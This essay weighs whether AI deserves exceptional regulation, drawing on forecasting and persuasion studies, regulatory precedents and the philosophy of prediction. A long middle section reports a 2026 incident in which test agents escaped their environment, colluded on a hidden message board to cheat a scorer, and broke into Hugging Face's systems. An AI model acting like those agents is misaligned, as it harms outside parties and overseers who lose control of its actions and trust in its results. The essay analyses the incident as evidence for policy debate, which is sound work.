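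On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot in Texas, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

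One cup is weak evidence that AI forecasts better than the best human forecasters. The human entrants may not have been the best in the world, the contest covered only the next four months, and taking three of the top five places is less impressive if a large share of the entrants were bots. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the startups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

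The Forecasting Research Institute published better evidence in July. On its changing set of test questions, AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, goes a little further and says that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was weaker than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

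The parity seen so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view as well as their opponents', because if people are close to the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The next few seasons will be more informative. If AI kept pulling away from the best human teams, that would show that the teams had been well short of the limit. However, purely human teams will become harder to find, because leading forecasters already use AI for research.

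AI forecasting makes a practical difference even if it only matches superforecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one startup's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

### Persuading people

The evidence on persuasion comes from a larger and more controlled comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

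The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control chat, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

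The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more participants' opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

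Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that speed gives machines a great advantage in chess but is irrelevant in most areas. Persuasion by text now looks like another exception. The debaters also seem to have been some way from any limit on how far a short conversation can change a person's opinion. However, the experiment did not test people with simple tools, because the platform stopped everyone from pasting in text, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply.

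When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

The fourth experiment comes closer to the prediction because it measured an action rather than a change of opinion. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

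Giving away money is against a person's financial interest, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of test in their 2025 essay. An earlier study had measured whether AI could persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, and they pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. They can make the same objection to the £1 experiment without changing the terms of their prediction. A closer test would be whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at talking people out of their savings. No ethics board would approve that experiment, so the first good evidence might come from police investigations of real fraud.

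The prediction as written still holds, but it may be the wrong one for judging whether people can control AI. Someone who supervises an AI system can make a disastrous decision without acting against his own interest, just by believing a false claim, such as that it is safe to give the system more access. The experiments on opinion are relevant to that danger, and AI clearly beat trained humans in them.

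### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and had relaxed some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

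Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on tasks they couldn't do.

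According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents rarely gave up. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

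The investigation had limits. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

### Lost control or poor supervision?

One of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one we will get, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI also called it a warning shot and said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that it was the most autonomy he had seen in a language model's cyber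 operations. Gary Marcus, who is usually sceptical about AI progress, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people were right to be concerned.

Others blame OpenAI. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that basic engineering would have prevented the breach. She thinks OpenAI benefits from crediting its models with autonomy they lack, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

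There is good evidence of poor supervision. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know the board existed. The security team's repairs unintentionally cleared the board, and agents rebuilt it within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

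OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT, CyberScoop reported. This suggests that ordinary safeguards help a great deal, but it doesn't show that they are enough. As an invented example, if one run in 100 goes wrong without the safeguards and one in 10,000 with them, a company that starts a million runs a day would still have 100 failures a day.

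The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in some complex systems small failures inevitably combine into large ones. Perrow thought societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons because of such accidents, so calling an accident normal in his sense can be a reason to treat a technology as an exception.

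The two explanations are compatible. Khlaaf explains the lack of safeguards that would have stopped the agents, and the advocates are asking why the agents did something that had to be stopped. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's gate unlocked is to blame if it escapes, but tigers still need stronger gates than tortoises do. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing. This makes it harder to blame the breach on one company's carelessness, though several companies in a hurry could all be careless in the same way.

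The breach is also the best evidence so far on whether AI systems act on goals of their own. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was trying to get a passing score, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for. But the advocates' argument does not depend on malice, and Russell's coffee robot has none. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the prototype, and that training had then reinforced it.

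Pinker expected a clever machine to understand what people had asked of it. Some of the agents did, but understanding the limits of the task didn't keep them within those limits. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and then put the goal first. In 2018 Pinker could also say that no AI program had moved toward taking over the lab, but in July 2026 agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

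Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, although here it lasted only days and was aimed at a test score. The reports describe no agent planning for its own survival after the test. The agents also interfered with each other, and most activity on the board stopped soon after many of the runs ended.

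Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the breach in their favour, since they recommend the kind of monitoring and restricted access that OpenAI failed to maintain. But they had also written that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and the breach involved a prototype that had no customers. In early September 2026, their list of their most important essays included nothing about the breach, and a web search found no response from them elsewhere.

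### How fast is too fast?

The pace criterion compares AI's progress with institutions' ability to adapt, so applying it requires measuring both. AI's forecasting ability gives a rough idea of its progress. In February, Metaculus expected AI to surpass professional forecasters in mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI matched superforecasters on a different test.

Businesses are adopting AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms were using AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. The survey counts firms rather than hours of work, so it includes firms that rarely use AI. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion better than they fit predictions of sudden upheaval.

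But firms that have not adopted AI are not adapting to it either, and it can still harm them. The relevant comparison is between the speed of AI and the speed of the people responsible for keeping it safe. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first post. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the larger attack on Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI knows as much about these systems as anyone, and it was still too slow. It has since tightened its safeguards and delayed some training, so the failure may reflect its habits in July more than the limits of what a company can do.

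### Can AI agents do AI research?

Self-improvement would make pace a much more serious concern, and AI systems already help develop new ones. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. AI agents have also beaten experts at narrow, automatically scored tasks, such as making a small language model train faster.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the harder task of writing a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and was given the central question of a different unpublished paper, so it could not look up the answer. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the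 other 1.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators. Nine out of 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own.

The agents showed poor judgment. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and never started over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them their drafts were not good enough, they added caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. In a second trial of one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes.

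Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the same question in their own way. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research. Several of the main researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are also known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon escape human control. The team published the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others could check them.

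A more basic uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Agents may already be good at the work that matters if most progress comes from many small improvements that a computer can score. But if progress depends on recognising a good question and abandoning a bad approach, agents in the summer of 2026 were not close to achieving it alone.

These agents also behaved very differently from those that attacked Hugging Face. Kirgis and colleagues found no serious attempt to cheat, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. They were different models with a different task, and they could still write up a disappointing result. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the breach as typical of all AI agents, or the good conduct of agents in two research projects as proof that the problem is rare.

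### The criteria one by one

In the table, "met" means that existing systems have the property, whether or not it makes them dangerous. "Not shown" also describes existing systems and is not a prediction about future ones. The last row adds a requirement suggested by the comparison with companies. The system must be able to continue without human cooperation.

A record kept by survivors cannot settle the criterion of no second attempt, so advocates have to argue for it from the other criteria.

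| Criterion | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Own goals | Partly met | Agents knowingly went beyond their task and attacked Hugging Face, but they were pursuing a test score and showed no lasting aims |
| Beyond human ability | Partly met | AI beats expert persuaders in text and roughly equals top forecasters, but it failed at open-ended research |
| No second attempt | Not shown | Hugging Face survived the breach, and OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards |
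| Trained, not designed | Met | OpenAI had to investigate after the breach to find out why its own agents had behaved as they did |
| Copying | Partly met | OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests, but people started those runs and supplied the computers |
| Self-improvement | Partly met | Agents do the engineering and improve results that a computer can score, but original authors rejected both of their research papers |
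| Pace | Partly met | OpenAI reacted too slowly to its own agents, while the share of US firms using AI rose only from about 18% to 22% in eight months |
| Independence from people | Not shown | The agents ran on computers that people owned and maintained, and the attack wound down after many of the runs ended |

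## Would advocates accept the same restrictions on other technologies?

One way to look for special pleading is to compare the restrictions advocates want for AI with those they accept or reject for other technologies. An exchange in May 2026 invited that comparison. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and found that the economic evidence so far mostly fits it. He agreed that new technologies normally bring bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a chaotic period before safety rules catch up. But he asked what would happen if AI, unlike cars, began to improve itself.

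Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal because it develops capabilities that even its developers do not foresee. He thought this might justify extraordinary regulation, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

Thompson's criterion is a version of "trained, not designed", and it also fits medicines, because nobody can predict all of a drug's effects from its chemical formula. From 1957 a German company sold thalidomide as a safe sedative, and it caused malformations in about 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, an American official, refused to approve it because she wanted better evidence of its safety. Governments now require trials before a drug is sold, and few people find that extraordinary, so an advocate who wants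 similar tests for AI is applying a familiar rule.

Some technology enthusiasts, however, think drug regulators cause more deaths through delay than they prevent. Those who also want a regulator to approve AI models have to explain why delay is justified for AI but not for drugs. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doesn't face this problem because he opposes such a regulator. In remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he objected that the American agencies for medicines and aviation take years to approve new products.

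### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Thompson did not say exactly what extraordinary regulation would be, so Kapoor and Narayanan listed three features that make an intervention extraordinary. It responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order. An intervention need not have all three features, but each one raises the standard of justification. A precaution is also more extraordinary if a less restrictive measure would work.

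Laws often aim to prevent harm before it happens. An article in Lawfare describes how American regulators approve a new aeroplane before it flies and set rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers. Advocates of treating AI as uniquely dangerous rarely object to these restrictions.

Whether a restriction falls on the wrong people depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If a thief uses a model to rob a bank, the developer is roughly like a crowbar manufacturer. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no malicious user, and a restriction on OpenAI would have fallen on the company responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is mostly about misuse, so their second mark has little force against restrictions meant to prevent misalignment, the danger advocates stress most.

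The third mark concerns how a government acts, not how much it restricts. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill lacks this mark because it goes through Congress, but it is far more restrictive than an executive order that asks companies for voluntary tests.

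### Four precedents

Kapoor and Narayanan also appeal to history. In two of their cases, the government tried to restrict a technology and later retreated. In another it expanded its powers, and in another it left the technology alone. The table compares each case with AI.

| Technology | Government response | Property shared with AI | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Export controls, a criminal investigation and proposals for backdoors | Easy to copy | People designed it and understood how it worked |
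| Bomb-making instructions | A bill against distributing them online | Easy to copy | A person must still build the bomb |
| Dynamite | More surveillance | None of the seven criteria, but it made individuals much more destructive | It does nothing until someone lights it |
| Automated bug-finding tools | No special restriction | Easy to copy, and better than people at one task | They do not choose victims or carry out attacks |

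In the 1990s the American government feared that encryption would stop the police from reading criminals' messages. It restricted exports, proposed that all encryption include a way for the government to decrypt messages, and investigated a programmer under a law on arms exports. Protesters printed an encryption algorithm's code on T-shirts. Courts and the executive branch eventually lifted the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

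The 1990s dispute over encryption is good evidence that software is hard to contain. A large AI model is much bigger than an encryption program, but once a company has published one, nobody can recall it. The dispute is much weaker evidence about danger, because even if the government's fears about wiretaps had come true, Congress would have had plenty of time to change the law. Someone who defended encryption then can consistently favour restrictions on AI today, provided their argument doesn't rest only on how easily software can be copied.

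The bomb-making bill is a harder case for advocates. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced it in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet, but the version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Many people who would defend a chemistry manual as free speech would still want a developer to withhold a model that explains the same chemistry. The distinction is fair if the model gives much more help than the manual, for instance by finding and correcting a beginner's mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving one group of beginners the model and another only the manual. If the two groups do equally well, restricting the model and not the manual is special pleading.

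Kapoor and Narayanan cite dynamite as a case where people accepted more government power, because the terrorism that followed its invention encouraged FBI surveillance. On one night in June 1919, anarchists set off bombs in several American cities, including one at the home of Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer. Federal agents then arrested thousands of suspected radicals, many without warrants. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, these raids were more extraordinary than the licences that American explosives dealers need today. Advocates can also use this precedent to argue that controlling a few makers of a dangerous product may spare everyone else from surveillance, though the argument works best while only a few companies can make the product.

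Bug-finding tools have long outperformed people. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until one makes it crash, which often reveals a security flaw. Such tools are free, and defenders have gained a lot from them because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, when a 15-year-old brought down major shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

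The precedent of fuzzers shows that surpassing people at a task is not enough to justify an exception. But a fuzzer only reports the crash. A person still has to work out how to exploit the flaw, choose a target and carry out the attack. In July 2026, two months after Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, AI agents did all three at Hugging Face.

### Resilience and its weakness

Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. To protect against hacking, a government could pay people who report flaws and use AI to probe the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids before criminals do. To protect against biological attacks, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

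Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting AI models would be fragile because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear non-proliferation has required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equally effective physical bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. A cheaper way to train models could also suddenly make the restrictions useless. To keep up, governments would have to license more models, restrict what researchers can publish, and do the same for the next powerful digital technology.

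Some resilience measures also share features of extraordinary interventions. Screening DNA orders, for example, inconveniences honest biologists because of what someone else might do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this burden without contradicting themselves, because they treat extraordinariness as a matter of degree. So they disagree with Thompson less about whether to burden innocent people than about how much to burden them.

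Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the weakness of their proposal, which is that governments have been slow to invest in resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies and local organisations, and the American government is bad at all of this. Even transparency and auditing, which both camps support, had produced no concrete federal action by May 2026. Restricting a few AI companies is more tempting because the president can do it alone. They warn that a government that neglects resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

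This admission weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison, which sets restrictions as governments would probably carry them out, with leaks and growing demands for power, against resilience as governments ought to carry it out. If a hospital will not secure its computers this year, delaying a dangerous model by three months may help a lot, as long as the hospital uses the time. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, because they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

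Resilience can also help against misaligned AI, since a secure hospital network keeps out rogue AI agents as well as thieves, but it could not help after a disaster that killed everyone.

### Rules that would restrict other things too

Advocates' best evidence of consistency is a general rule that also restricts other technologies. One candidate is Buterin's preference for defensive technologies, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. His rule favours encryption and disfavours engineered viruses, and neither judgement depends on AI.

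Buterin's rule does not single out AI. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders if hospitals get it first and attackers if criminals do, so the rule would favour some uses of AI. To justify exceptional caution about AI as a whole, he still needs his separate argument that a superintelligent AI might leave no survivors.

Nick Bostrom proposed a stricter rule in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would have been almost impossible, and a few murderous people could have destroyed city after city. If only one person in ten million wanted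 to do so, that would be about 800 people worldwide.

He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause great destruction. He defines devastation as any event that kills at least 15% of the world's population or halves global economic output for more than ten years.

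Bostrom describes several ways a technology could be a black ball. It could make mass destruction easy for individuals, as in the home-made bomb example. It could give powerful states a strong incentive to attack first. It could lead millions of people to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster, as with pollution. Or it could have a hidden danger that its inventors discover too late. For example, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as expected because the bomb's designers had misjudged how one of its ingredients would react.

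Bostrom's rule passes the test of independence because someone with no opinion about AI can apply it to engineered viruses or new explosives. An advocate who uses it against AI must also accept strict controls on other technologies, such as machines that make DNA, and many advocates do. But under the rule, AI is one of several possible black balls, so the rule supports unusual caution about AI but doesn't show that AI is uniquely dangerous.

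The hypothesis also implies that if individuals could easily cause mass destruction, constant surveillance might be the only effective prevention. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He does not say that governments should build it now, and he recognises that a tyrant could use it. Buterin fears concentration of power about as much as he fears AI, so he cannot adopt Bostrom's rule without qualification.

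### The test of nuclear power

Many advocates of caution about AI support nuclear power and think excessive fear of it has done harm. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI policy, acknowledges that calls to regulate speculative AI risks in advance look similar to earlier calls for what may have been excessive regulation of nuclear energy. Are these advocates holding AI developers to a standard they themselves consider unreasonable for reactors?

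Bostrom's rule applies differently to nuclear reactors and uranium enrichment. A reactor accident can be terrible, but it does not devastate a civilisation. An international group of experts estimated in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Air pollution from coal kills far more people every year. Enriching uranium is more dangerous, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. An advocate can therefore support both new reactors and strict inspections of enrichment plants, as governments already do in principle under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

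Advocates can defend the distinction between AI and nuclear reactors better by comparing worst cases than by citing reactors' long safety record, since AI's developers could ask for the same chance to build one. In 1957, when the American nuclear industry was just beginning, a government study estimated that a very severe accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. Such an estimate was possible because a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, which can spread only so far. Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI.

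The lack of an upper limit on AI's potential harm justifies more caution only if the extreme outcomes are plausible. An advocate who wants AI regulators, but not nuclear regulators, to worry about remote accidents still has to defend the argument that misalignment could lead, step by step, to human extinction. If that argument fails, the advocate's support for nuclear power makes their position on AI look worse.

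### A developer asks for limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants limits on a technology that his own company develops. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the breach of Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

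Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then.

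In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a regulator could stop a frontier company from releasing, training or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and that compliance would be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Amodei had already compared the outside evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In this part of the plan, he is asking the government to extend familiar rules to AI rather than invent special ones.

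Amodei's plan is only partly extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria. It acts mainly on anticipated harm, although Hugging Face has already suffered some. It burdens developers for their own misaligned systems as well as for other people's misuse. But it does not bypass normal lawmaking, since Amodei asks Congress to act. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, notes that decisions to block models would follow "a defined administrative process". Amodei also wants companies to remain liable under existing law for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obey the new rules, according to a quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

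A critic could object that even this plan regulates a technology instead of its harmful uses. Arkoudas argues in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that the law punishes stabbings without restricting knives, and that regulators should handle AI industry by industry, as they already do with the software in reactors and aircraft. This approach works well for a faulty medical program, but it would have missed the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach, which had no customers and belonged to no regulated industry.

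Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement is harder to match with an existing rule. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for work on safety. Chip designers face no such delay when they use the newest chips to design better ones. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

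Research on recombinant DNA is a closer precedent. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, partly because altered bacteria might escape and multiply. The following year they met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which were later relaxed as the danger proved smaller than feared. People who approve of that pause can consistently support a waiting period for AI, especially if regulators would shorten it if evidence showed that the danger was smaller than expected.

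Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that it lasts only 14 days. A company may reasonably accept less delay alone than it would if its rivals had to wait too, but that is still a reason for someone other than the companies to set the limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan asked supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. Amodei answers in part by rejecting a general pause and exempting smaller companies. He would also block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI reports that he leaves a qualified agency to choose the levels. Until it does, nobody can tell how many models the rule would block.

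## Does it matter if a criterion was chosen after the conclusion?

If the agency in Amodei's plan chose its levels after seeing the models, it could set them just low enough to catch the models it already distrusted. Critics suspect advocates of doing something similar with AI as a whole, fearing it first and then looking for a property that it has and the printing press lacks. Advocates can answer that whether a property is dangerous doesn't depend on when someone thought of it. Since the 1840s, philosophers of science have debated the closely related question of whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theorist predicted it than when he built the theory to fit it.

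### Whewell and Peirce against Mill and Keynes

The Cambridge polymath William Whewell thought that a true theory must predict new phenomena as well as explain known ones. He argued that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes his 1843 remark that such successes are suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar", and that it is strange for scientific thinkers to care about them. The economist John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

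Keynes also explained why so many people think the timing matters. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason to believe it. Suppose one doctor says before a trial that a drug will lower blood pressure, because she knows that it widens blood vessels, and another says so only after reading the results. The first doctor's claim has better support because she knows how the drug works, not because she spoke first. If she had guessed, speaking first would add nothing.

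Charles Sanders Peirce wanted investigators to name the property they were looking for before they examined a sample. Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists him on Whewell's side. Peirce took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who had died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. This gives us no reason to expect the same of the sixth poet, because Peirce found the pattern by searching the ages for one, and a patient person can find some pattern in any five numbers.

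Keynes could agree about the poets, because the digits of a person's age have no connection with dying, no matter when somebody notices the pattern. On his view, an advocate who thought of copying only after he came to fear AI has as good an argument as one who thought of it beforehand, provided that copying does make harm worse.

### Why a late choice is still a warning sign

In *The Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (1998) imagines his two sons shooting arrows at barns. One hits the bullseye of a target. The other shoots first and then paints a bullseye around his arrow. Only the first son deserves credit for archery, and many people think prediction beats accommodation (fitting a theory to known data) for the same reason. Lipton replies that they are confusing the theory with the theorist. The theorist takes a risk only if he predicts, but the theory's claims about the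 world are the same in both cases, and different data would have counted against it in both.

Lipton thinks a better argument is that scientists who already know the results may fudge a theory to fit them, perhaps without noticing. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and when they learned that some things gain weight as they burn, a few proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A scientist who doesn't know the result has no reason to add such an oddity, because she can't tell which one she will need. Lipton compares her to a doctor in a double-blind trial, whose judgement is more reliable because he doesn't know which patients received the drug.

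Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the worry in terms of overfitting. All measurements contain some error, and a curve flexible enough to pass through every point will follow the errors too, so it predicts new points badly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against this.

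They guard against this with a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log probability of −20, and a wavy curve with ten parameters has −15. The line scores −22 and the curve scores −25, so the line will probably do better with new data even though the curve fits the known data better.

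Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before forming hers. If anyone can inspect and score both theories, knowing how each scientist arrived at hers provides no further evidence. But if the theories or the methods are hidden, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more than Annie's, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed.

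Advocates of an exception for AI publish their criteria, so readers can examine them and have less need to know how the advocates chose them. But no formula scores a list of dangerous properties, and people judge their own reasoning generously. If advocates chose their criteria after reaching their conclusion, that is a good reason for someone else to check the list.

Claims built from known data are often well supported by that data. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who averages a class's test scores. The average could hardly have better support than the scores it was calculated from. An advocate who chooses criteria so that they classify the telephone as safe and AI as dangerous has weaker support for them. The telephone's long record confirms that it is safe, but the danger of AI is what he is trying to prove, so a criterion gains no support from agreeing with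 that conclusion.

### How a long list makes anything unique

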